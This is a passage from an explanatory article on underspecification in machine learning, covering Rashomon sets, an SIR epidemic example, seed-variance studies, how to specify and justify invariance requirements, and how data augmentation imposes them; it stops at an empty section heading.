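# Narrowing underspecification in machine learning with invariance requirements, data augmentation and domain constraints

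## Why training data leave a model's behaviour undetermined

To build a predictive model with machine learning, a developer gathers examples, which are inputs with known answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or patient records with the later diagnosis. The developer then chooses a family of models and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters until its answers come close to the known ones. Usually a great many models in the family come equally close. They do about equally well on data that resemble the examples but may differ widely on other data, such as pictures from a new camera, patients in another country or the later course of an epidemic. This is called underspecification. One group of remedies adds knowledge that the examples do not contain. The developer specifies something the model must ignore or respect and builds that requirement into the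 training or the model itself. For instance, a model that examines photographs of skin lesions can be required to ignore which way up the camera was.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), first released as a preprint in 2020, popularised the term "underspecification". Most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

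### Pipelines, validation and the set of good models

A training pipeline is the full procedure that trains and validates a model. It includes the data and their cleaning, the family of models, the training algorithm with all its settings, and the final check. That check is normally held-out validation, in which the developer sets aside a random part of the data before training and afterwards measures the model's accuracy on it. Because the split is random, the held-out part has the same distribution as the training part. Strictly speaking, a good score is therefore evidence only of the model's accuracy on data from that distribution. Inputs from any other distribution are called off-distribution.

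The usual training rule is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n examples, each an input x with its label y, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction falls from the label, ERM looks for the model h with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training data, and its only criterion is a model's average loss on them. It therefore does not distinguish between two models with the same average loss.

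How many such ties there are is a question about the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class H whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{h\in H:\ R(h)\le \min_{h'\in H}R(h')+\varepsilon\}$$

The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible and equally plausible accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into modelling in 2001, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, recount in their review of 80 papers on the subject. They find the definition by loss alone too narrow. In their version two models belong to the same set if they differ by less than a threshold on every measure that the developer uses to choose between models. The change looks pedantic, but it has a practical side: a developer who adds a measure to the selection can make the set smaller. (Members of the set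 can also contradict each other about the same person or picture, which goes by the name of predictive multiplicity and has measures of its own.)

A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out accuracy that behave differently on other data. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. They say that which model the pipeline returns can depend on the random starting values of the parameters, the order in which the examples arrive, or even the hardware.

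### When the data favour the wrong model, and when they favour none

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model that validates well may fail in use. To illustrate the difference, suppose a model predicts heart attacks from a patient's blood pressure and the code of the clinic that took the reading. Blood pressure is a causal feature, meaning that it influences the outcome being predicted. The clinic code is a spurious feature, meaning that its association with heart attacks holds in the training records but may change elsewhere.

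Suppose one clinic specialises in cardiac patients, so that the code carries information that blood pressure lacks. A rule that uses blood pressure alone gets 80% of held-out patients right, and a rule that also uses the code gets 85%. ERM will then select the second rule, and more records from the same city won't change that. This is a structural conflict, because the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature.

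If the clinic instead admits patients strictly by blood pressure, its code repeats what the reading already shows. A rule based on the reading, a rule based on the code and any blend of the two then all score 80%. The pipeline is underspecified because nothing in it selects the sound model, even though that model is in the Rashomon set and scores as well as the others.

Forbidding the clinic code lowers held-out accuracy by five points in the conflict case, where the developer has to argue that the loss is justified, but does not lower it in the underspecified case. The two cases also tend to differ when the model is trained repeatedly. Under a structural conflict, the runs should fail in the same way because relying on the clinic code improves the score in every run, whereas under underspecification they can behave differently. Variation between runs therefore indicates underspecification,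 but consistency does not rule it out, because every run of an underspecified pipeline may settle on the clinic code if it is easier to fit.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues warm up with a model small enough to work by hand. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into the shares that are susceptible (s), infected (i) and removed by recovery or death (r):

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta s i,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta s i-\frac{i}{D},\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{i}{D}$$

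Here β is the transmission rate per day and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and this difference is practically all that early case counts can determine. The later course of the epidemic depends on the ratio of β to 1/D, which is R0 = βD, the number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Clum (2020) points out in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* that this ratio cannot be calculated from the difference.

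How much hangs on it becomes clear from the peak. Infections stop rising when s has fallen to 1/R0. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s), and integrating from the start (s ≈ 1, i ≈ 0) gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0. Setting s = 1/R0 yields

$$i_{\max}=1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}$$

which is also the simplest case of a general result by Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026), in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*. Suppose that early counts show growth of 0.1 a day. Then β = 0.1 + 1/D, so R0 = 1 + 0.1D, and every value of D supplies a model that fits:

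| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth (per day) | R0 | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | about 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | about 6% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | about 15% |

The number of people ill at the same time differs tenfold between the top and bottom rows, and the early data provide no basis for choosing between them. A fitting program will still return one answer, which may depend on where its search started.

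A constraint narrows the set of acceptable models only along the quantities that it restricts. Conservation of the population, for example, restricts neither β nor D. The right-hand sides of the three equations add up to zero whatever β and D are, so s + i + r = 1 in every row of the table, and requiring conservation removes no row. The effect of a constraint also depends on the family of models. Conservation would exclude something if the model were, for example, a neural network that forecasts the three shares separately and could let them add up to 1.1. Measuring D, by contrast, does narrow the set here. If doctors follow patients and find that they stay infectious for ten days, then β has to be 0.2 and only one pair is left. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows more generally that the early growth rate yields the transmission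 rate once the recovery rate is known. Even a rough estimate of D helps. If D is between five and ten days, the peak lies between 6% and 15%.

Without the approximation s ≈ 1, perfect data would determine both parameters even from a stretch of the epidemic before the peak, but this helps very little in practice. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in ten million people with β = 0.21 and 1/D = 0.07, a true R0 of 3, added noise to the daily counts, and fitted the model to 1,000 such data sets. The estimates fell tightly along a line on which β − 1/D stays constant, and the implied R0 ran from 1.88 to 5.01, although the data extended to the time when over half the population had caught the disease. The noise was heavy (a standard deviation of some 32,000 cases a day) and chosen for illustration, but their analysis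 explains why the estimates are most uncertain along that line. Raising or lowering both rates by the same amount changes the trajectory least.

Observations from around or after the peak would distinguish the pairs. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) likewise found, in simulations, that estimating recovery rates requires longer windows of data than estimating transmission rates. A forecaster lacks these later observations when the forecast would be useful, and a developer who trains on one hospital's images similarly lacks images from the next hospital.

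### Rerunning the pipeline

Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues ran pipelines many times, changing only a detail that should not matter, and compared the resulting models on stress tests. These tests use inputs designed to probe a required behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not measure. In most experiments they changed the random seed, a number that fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples.

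For images, D'Amour and Heller trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, using different random seeds. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on the ordinary validation set, at 75.9% ± 0.11. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the same kind of photograph. On some of the stress tests, they report, accuracy varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the standard set. They then repeated the experiment with BiT-L, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only in the last stage of training. The pattern was similar, so the extra data had not removed it.

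Models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more by random seed on images from a new type of camera than one would expect from their ordinary validation scores. Skin-disease classifiers with stable overall accuracy varied in accuracy on particular skin types. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, the seed affected how much they relied on operational signals, which reflect how the hospital runs, rather than physiological ones. Language models built on BERT, a widely used text encoder, varied in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation.

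The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic variants instead of the seed. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait or disease by adding up the small effects of many variants. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so within one population several of them can represent the same cluster almost equally well, but they may not be interchangeable in a population with a different ancestry. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that used different variants to represent the clusters, then ranked the scores by accuracy in the training population and again by accuracy in another. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.135, so a score's rank in the training population barely predicted its rank in the other.

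Reruns are a conservative probe, because they visit only those models that the training algorithm is inclined to find. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) gives an idea of what they miss. Its method searches deliberately for accurate models that rely on different inputs. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer data set, the search produced three high-performing models whose important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary runs. A researcher with only the ten runs could easily have taken their agreement for a finding about cancer. (Relying on different genes does not prove that the models would also predict differently for new patients, and the ten runs against three alternatives come from a single data set.)

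### Larger and newer models

The problem was first found in older models, and the evidence on whether scale solves it is mixed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of language models with different seeds differed during training. The larger models' predictions diverged and then converged again, while the smaller models' predictions did not converge again. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. Size therefore appears to help, at least for the average word.

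Models that predict the average word about equally well can still differ widely when they learn a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave a city's coordinates. Each model then learned to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities, from examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from the two regions. Losses in the initial training all fell within 5% of each other, yet accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Validation accuracy revealed little of this difference. The median model scored 0.89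 on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on, and models that never learned to handle the mixed test scored as well on those examples as models that did. Of the 27 models with the lowest initial loss, two were among the 15 best on the mixed test, about as many as expected by chance.

In another version of the setup, Yang and Park gave the model the true coordinates of each city, and mixed-region accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left accuracy at 0.17, so adding coordinates helped only when they were correct. Like the measurement of D in the epidemic, the true coordinates supplied outside knowledge that removed most of the ambiguity.

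The study is a company preprint on a toy world, so it would be rash to apply its numbers to commercial systems. Seeds also mattered for later learning in Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters. These models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 50 training runs at five sizes. Even the largest model in the collection is tiny by current standards, and training a frontier model fifty times as an experiment is too expensive for anyone. It is therefore still unclear whether the largest models are underspecified to the same degree.

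Training many models from different random seeds and keeping the one that does best on a stress test sometimes works, but a seed that does well on one test may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds on two test sets for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. For models of handwritten digits, the correlation between results on the two sets was at least 96.6%. For models trained on images of frost on Mars, it fell as low as 31.1%. Seed variance also weakens ordinary claims of progress. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that this variance raises the amount of evidence needed to say that one medical-imaging model beats another.

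### Stating what a model must ignore

Instead of choosing among trained models afterwards, developers can specify beforehand how the model should behave. The most common such requirement is invariance, which means that the output stays the same when a stated transformation changes the input. For a model f and a transformation T, f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x that the requirement covers. For example, a classifier of skin lesions should give the same diagnosis for a photograph and its rotated copy. If the output should change along with the input, the right requirement is equivariance, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the output. For example, if a chemist rotates a molecule, the forces that a model predicts on its atoms should rotate with it.

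Developers can impose such demands in several ways. Data augmentation trains the model on transformed copies of the data, with the labels kept or changed to match. A symmetric architecture builds the invariance or equivariance into the model's calculations, so that it holds for every input and any parameter values. Physical and shape constraints rule out or penalise predictions that break a known law or direction of effect, such as a prediction that risk falls as the dose of a poison rises. Invariant risk minimization trains on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal for each source.

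Ganesh and colleagues class augmentation as an intentional choice, one that lets a developer move through the Rashomon set without training many models, and contrast it with arbitrary choices such as the random seed. How far an intentional choice narrows the set depends on what it requires of the model. A lesion classifier that is perfectly invariant to rotation may still depend on the make of the camera, and an epidemic model that keeps its total population constant may still peak at 1.5% or at 15%.

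## Deriving and justifying invariance requirements from domain knowledge

Before a developer can build an invariance into a model, someone has to write it down, and the first version tends to read like "the pedestrian detector must tolerate fog". Nobody could test a detector against that sentence. It leaves open how thick the fog may be, which pedestrians count and whether one missed frame is a failure. A complete invariance requirement fixes six things: the transformation, its range, the inputs it covers, the relation that should hold between the two outputs, the tolerance on that relation, and the acceptable rate of violations. In symbols,

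$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;T\sim Q}\Big[\,d\big(f(T(x)),\,T'(f(x))\big)>\tau\,\Big]\le\delta$$

Here P is the distribution of the inputs covered, and Q is the distribution of transformations within the range. T′ is the matching change in the output, which for an invariance is no change. The distance d measures how far the two outputs depart from the required relation, τ is the tolerance, and δ is the permitted violation rate. Q is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether a model passes. If 90% of the test fog is light haze, a detector that fails in all the thick fog can still meet a 10% limit on violations.

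### Completing the fog requirement

Fog weakens the light that arrives from an object and adds a whitish veil, and both effects grow with distance. A common model replaces the brightness I of each pixel by

$$I'=I\,e^{-\beta z}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta z})$$

where z is the distance to the object, A the brightness of the fog and β its density. This is the transformation. It ignores droplets on the lens and the glare of headlights, which would need requirements of their own.

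The range of β depends on the conditions in which the manufacturer lets the car drive itself. If it does so only when visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5%, is at least 100 metres, then β is at most about 0.03 per metre. At that density, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps about 30% of their contrast and one 150 metres away keeps about 1%. A requirement that covered everybody in the picture would therefore include people who are almost invisible, so it could instead be limited to pedestrians within 40 metres, in daylight.

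Fog does not move anyone, so the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian should stay where it was. Developers usually compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, and the tolerance might be a ratio of at least 0.7. (A detector that never draws a box is perfectly invariant to fog, so an accuracy requirement has to accompany this one.)

The permitted violation rate has to be based on how the rest of the car uses the detector's output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a detector that feeds a tracker, a component that follows objects from frame to frame. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and in the scenario of a stopped car ahead, five more misses lead to a crash. Isolated misses are therefore harmless. If misses were independent and happened in 10% of frames, the probability of missing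 an object in all nine frames of a given run would be one in a billion. But misses in fog are not independent, because a detector that misses a pale coat in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The permitted rate should therefore apply to whole approaches to an object rather than to individual frames.

| Part | Fog requirement (illustrative numbers) |
|---|---|
| Transformation | The scattering formula, applied to clear video with known distances |
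| Range | Visibility of 100 m or more, with all levels down to 100 m equally represented |
| Inputs covered | Daylight approaches to a pedestrian within 40 m |
| Relation between outputs | Same box as in the clear frame |
| Tolerance | Overlap ratio of at least 0.7 |
| Permitted violation rate | Nine consecutive bad frames in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches |

Developers seldom get this far in practice. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. The practitioners had difficulty specifying requirements upfront and often relied on scenarios and on the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which a system may operate. They also struggled to quantify quality and to detect when a vehicle leaves its domain. A guarantee for visibility above 100 metres is of little use if the car cannot detect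 that visibility has dropped to 60.

### Where the justification comes from

Physical symmetry is the firmest basis for a requirement. The energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on its orientation, so the range is every rotation, the tolerance is rounding error and the violation rate is zero. This requirement does not apply to a molecule in an electric field or on the surface of a catalyst, where orientation does affect energy.

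The measurement procedure can justify an invariance too. A technician may lay a tissue sample on a microscope slide at any angle, so the angle carries no information about the disease. Chest X-rays, however, have a standard orientation because radiographers position the patient and mark the sides. A mirrored X-ray shows the heart on the right, which is a real but rare condition, so a developer who adds flipped X-rays to the training data teaches the model to ignore that condition.

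Experts can also supply causal knowledge. For example, a cardiologist can confirm that a clinic's code has no effect on a patient's heart. Declared operating conditions contribute less, because they limit the range over which a requirement applies but don't establish that the right answer stays the same within that range.

Legal irrelevance differs from all of these because the attribute may well be predictive. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, although young men do cause more car accidents. An insurer's model must ignore sex even where this makes it less accurate. The transformation is hard to define because changing the entry for sex in an application leaves the first name, occupation and type of car unchanged, and someone has to decide which of these should change with it.

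### Ranges from human perception

For tasks that people normally do by eye, developers can measure the range of image changes that a model should tolerate. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed this and demonstrated it on an object detector. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a full procedure. Their rule is that an image change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either.

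They chose the transformations using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision, and kept the 954 hazards that could apply to a single image. Of the 50 transformations in two software collections, 45 corresponded to a hazard, and 31 of those also varied continuously. Keeping one transformation per checklist entry left eight: changes to the colour channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

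A transformation's setting is a poor measure of its effect, since the same brightening that improves a dark photograph spoils a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore defined a visual change score, Δv, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 − VIF. VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established estimate of how much of the original image's visual information remains after the transformation. Changes that are invisible or improve the picture count as 0.

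About 2,000 people recruited online saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every image, for a total of 80,000 judgements on ImageNet photographs. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, fitted a smooth curve and used a statistical test to find the point at which people started to do significantly worse. They did this once for correctness, meaning accuracy against the true label, and once for consistency, which needs no true labels because it measures whether the answer stays the same as for the original.

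For frost, the thresholds were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency. People tolerated defocus blur almost to the end of the scale (0.98 for correctness) but colour jitter only up to 0.48. Random 60% subsets of the ImageNet pictures gave statistically indistinguishable curves, so the thresholds hardly depended on which of those pictures were used. The kind of picture did matter, since the correctness threshold for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny, low-resolution photographs. A team that fits a different camera may therefore need to repeat the experiment.

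Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements at 95% confidence. This result is less damning than it sounds, because it depended on the tolerance, one of the six parts of a requirement. ResNet-50, for example, recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy in original images and 99.08% in noisy ones, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. The requirement tolerated no drop, so to pass at 95% confidence the model would have had to do better on noisy images than on original ones by 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.0 points. Even a perfect score on the noisy images would have been only 0.47 points better. With that much sampling uncertainty, ResNet-50 could not pass, but it would have passed a requirement that permitted a drop of 1.5 points.

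Comparing the two thresholds' requirements is more informative. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models ranked second for correctness but last for consistency. Its accuracy held up comparatively well, but its answers changed more often than any other model's.

A larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used the whole accuracy curve instead of a threshold. It compared 21 models with 7,718 people on 14 corruptions and 16 categories of object. No model matched human accuracy over the full range, although the best three were more accurate than people under very heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85). People did equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but most models did better with heavy uniform noise than with heavy Gaussian noise. Developers can therefore use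 one human experiment to set the range for several kinds of noise, but they still have to test the model on each kind.

Both studies cover only pixel-level changes, because VIF cannot measure the effect of a rotation. Older psychology experiments cover some of the other changes. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) cites human accuracy data for several of these, including occlusion and rotation, but notes that many experiments recorded only response times, which are unsuitable for setting a range.

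It has become less clear whether human tolerance is the right standard. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, devised six distortions unlikely to occur even in training data collected from the web, and tested 19 people on them in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and did so by a wide margin when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object. The models often made mistakes on different images than people did, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used background pixels, among other cues. A model can therefore meet a requirement based on human tolerance while relying on cues that would fail if the background changed. Measured human tolerance also depends on the experiment. A viewing limit of 200 milliseconds is fair for comparing a person with a network, but a driver can look for longer and would probably tolerate more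 distortion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, warn more generally that human bias can distort how such comparisons are interpreted.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The consistency requirement works without labels because it compares two outputs of the same model. Software testers have used this idea, called metamorphic testing, since the 1990s. A metamorphic relation states how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related, even if nobody knows what either output should be. For example, nobody can check by hand that a route planner has found the shortest way across a continent. But swapping the start and destination must leave the length unchanged if there are no one-way streets, and closing a road can never make the route shorter. The first relation is an invariance and the second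 an inequality. Equivariance and the fog requirement are also metamorphic relations.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a similar way of specifying behaviour for language models. It has three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises. An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not change the label, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a stated direction. For example, adding "and the crew was rude" to the complaint should not make its sentiment more positive. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers, so they don't compare outputs with each other. In one user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.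 In another, a team found new bugs in a commercial sentiment model that it had already tested extensively.

The catalogue of such relations has since grown large. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from the literature, implements 36 of them and reports 561,297 groups of tests on three large language models and four tasks. The tool is open source, and *LLMORPH* (2026) invites other developers to add the missing relations. False alarms, in which the two outputs break the stated relation although the model has done nothing wrong, remain a major problem. They can occur when the transformation alters the meaning. For example, replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in a hotel review keeps the dictionary sense but can turn criticism into praise. A requirement for language therefore also needs a check that the meaning has survived,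 because a paraphrase may not preserve it, whereas a rotation matrix always rotates a molecule correctly.

### When the stated invariance is wrong

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a digit classifier should be required to ignore only small rotations, perhaps up to 20 degrees. For mirror-image molecules, the requirement depends on the output being predicted. The two forms of carvone have the same energy, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, so a model should ignore reflection when predicting energy but not when predicting odour. Colour in photographs of rashes is harder to deal with, because the model should ignore the colour cast of a yellowish lamp but not redness of the skin, which is a symptom. A developer who randomly shifts all colours to imitate different lamps may also teach the model to disregard inflammation.

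Models can become invariant to features that matter even when nobody requires it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that could run backwards. It converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to score the 1,000 ImageNet categories and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, yet the network assigned them exactly the same probabilities as the first. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a model for predicting the label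 but not for using everything in the picture that bears on the label.

A badly chosen requirement can make this worse. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a model, and the usual defence trains the model to keep its answer under every change smaller than some size ε. This is an invariance requirement whose range is set by a distance between pixel values. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers with this defence were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label.

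Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. Let O(x) be the label that people give to an input x with true label y, and let ⊥ stand for "unrecognisable". The smallest change that turns x into something else is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert:\ O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the range contains an input whose label has changed, and a model that meets the requirement there must misclassify it. A smaller ε avoids this but allows errors on inputs further away that people would still label y. Any distance measure has this problem if it places some differently labelled input closer to x than one with the same label. A measure without this problem would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify every input by its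 nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of test digits if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The researchers altered digits within that limit and asked people what they saw. The model's answer matched theirs on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it assumed that the true label stays the same throughout the range. At a limit of 0.4, 88% of the manual alterations changed the label people gave, compared with 26% at 0.3. Showing a few altered digits to colleagues before training the model could have revealed this.

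### Who may set the range, and what the list leaves out

The person best placed to justify a range is someone who knows how the true label depends on the transformation, which is often not the developer. A dermatologist can say how far a colour may shift before a rash looks like something else, and a lawyer can say which details of an application must not affect the decision. They can only do so if the requirement is in terms they understand. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes that a specification for a learned component should have a formal meaning, permit automated reasoning and have limits that a person can understand by examining it. "Visibility of at least 100 metres" meets the last condition, but "up to 0.4 per pixel" doesn't, because nobody can picture which images of digits that includes.

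Experts will disagree about how much variation to allow, and averaging their limits hides the disagreement. If one dermatologist accepts a colour shift of up to 5% and another up to 15%, neither has justified a compromise of 10%. It would be better to make the requirement binding up to 5%, mark the range from 5% to 15% as disputed, record both experts' reasons and report test results for the two ranges separately. Experiments with many participants make disagreement easier to record. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, counted a digit's label as changed only if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on the new label.

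A missing invariance is harder to notice because it won't make any test of the written requirements fail. Hazard checklists help only to the extent that someone follows them up. For example, Hu and colleagues tested eight transformations, but fog was not one of them. Developers can also train several models that meet every written requirement, look for inputs on which the models disagree, and ask people which output is right.

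Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, carried out such a search with four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to withstand the same small pixel changes. They used an image generator and a search algorithm to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average over all four classifiers had to be about 50%, because each choice matched one of the two classifiers and not the other, but none of the four matched people clearly better than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual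 participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

All these classifiers had learned to withstand small changes to real photographs, but the generated pictures lay outside that range, where the training objective did not directly constrain the classifiers. An engineer may find the next requirement to write by studying what the disputed pictures have in common. The method cannot reveal a shortcut that all the models share. If every lesion classifier relies on the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious mole, the classifiers will agree, and someone will have to find the shortcut another way.

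## How data augmentation imposes an invariance

Data augmentation works with almost any model, because it changes only what the model trains on. Training on transformed copies of the examples in effect replaces the objective of ERM. The loss at each example becomes an average over transformations T drawn from a distribution Q:

$$\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(h(T(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

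For an equivariance, T′(y_i) replaces y_i. The developer's choice of Q determines how much each transformation counts in training, as it does in a test.

With four possible rotations, a developer could store four copies of every image and compute the average exactly. Angles that vary continuously rule this out, so training samples them. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples at random.
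2. Draw a transformation from Q for each example and apply it.
3. Compute the model's outputs on the transformed examples and their losses.
4. Compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and move the parameters θ a small step the other way.

In symbols, with step size η and batch S,

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\frac{\eta}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(h_\theta(T_i(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

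A photograph that comes up a hundred times during training therefore appears at a hundred different angles. Each update uses only one angle, but the average gradient over the random draws equals the gradient of the augmented objective.

### Why averaging reduces error

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, explain the benefit with group theory. A group is a set of transformations in which any two carried out in succession give another member, and every member can be undone. Rotations form a group. Chen and colleagues first assume that the data are exactly symmetric, so that a transformed example is as probable as the original and has the same label. Let f(X) be any quantity computed from a random example X, such as the loss or its gradient, and let f̄(X) be its average over all transformed copies of X. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and

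$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_{T}\,f(T(X))\big]$$

The last term is the variation among copies of the same example, which averaging removes. (Cropping an image cannot be undone, so crops do not form a group, but the variance reduction doesn't depend on that.)

One of their examples is a list of 100 unknown numbers that reads the same backwards, a crude stand-in for the symmetry of a face. Each number is measured once, with noise of variance 1. Using the measured list as the estimate gives a mean squared error of 1. Augmentation averages the list with its reversal, so the third reading, for example, is averaged with the 98th, which measures the same quantity. This reduces the error to one half. Simulations gave the same result.

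The gain increases with how much the gradient differs between copies of an example, and it is zero if the gradient is the same for every copy. In a simplified two-layer network whose inputs can be shifted circularly, the gain in efficiency was about half the number of input values. Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on all of CIFAR-10 and on half of it. Flips and crops improved test accuracy in both cases, especially with the smaller set.

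All this concerns random error from having too few examples, which is a different problem from underspecification. Under exact symmetry, the plain and augmented losses have the same expected value for every model, so augmentation would not change the ranking of models if data were unlimited. The formula for the efficiency gain also assumes a single best parameter setting, clearly separated from the rest, which an underspecified pipeline lacks.

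Augmentation is also a weaker constraint than allowing only invariant models, because models that violate the invariance remain available and only score worse on the transformed copies. Chen and colleagues point out that if only one parameter setting is invariant, a search restricted to invariant settings finds it exactly, while augmentation generally just gets closer to it.

### Strength against fidelity

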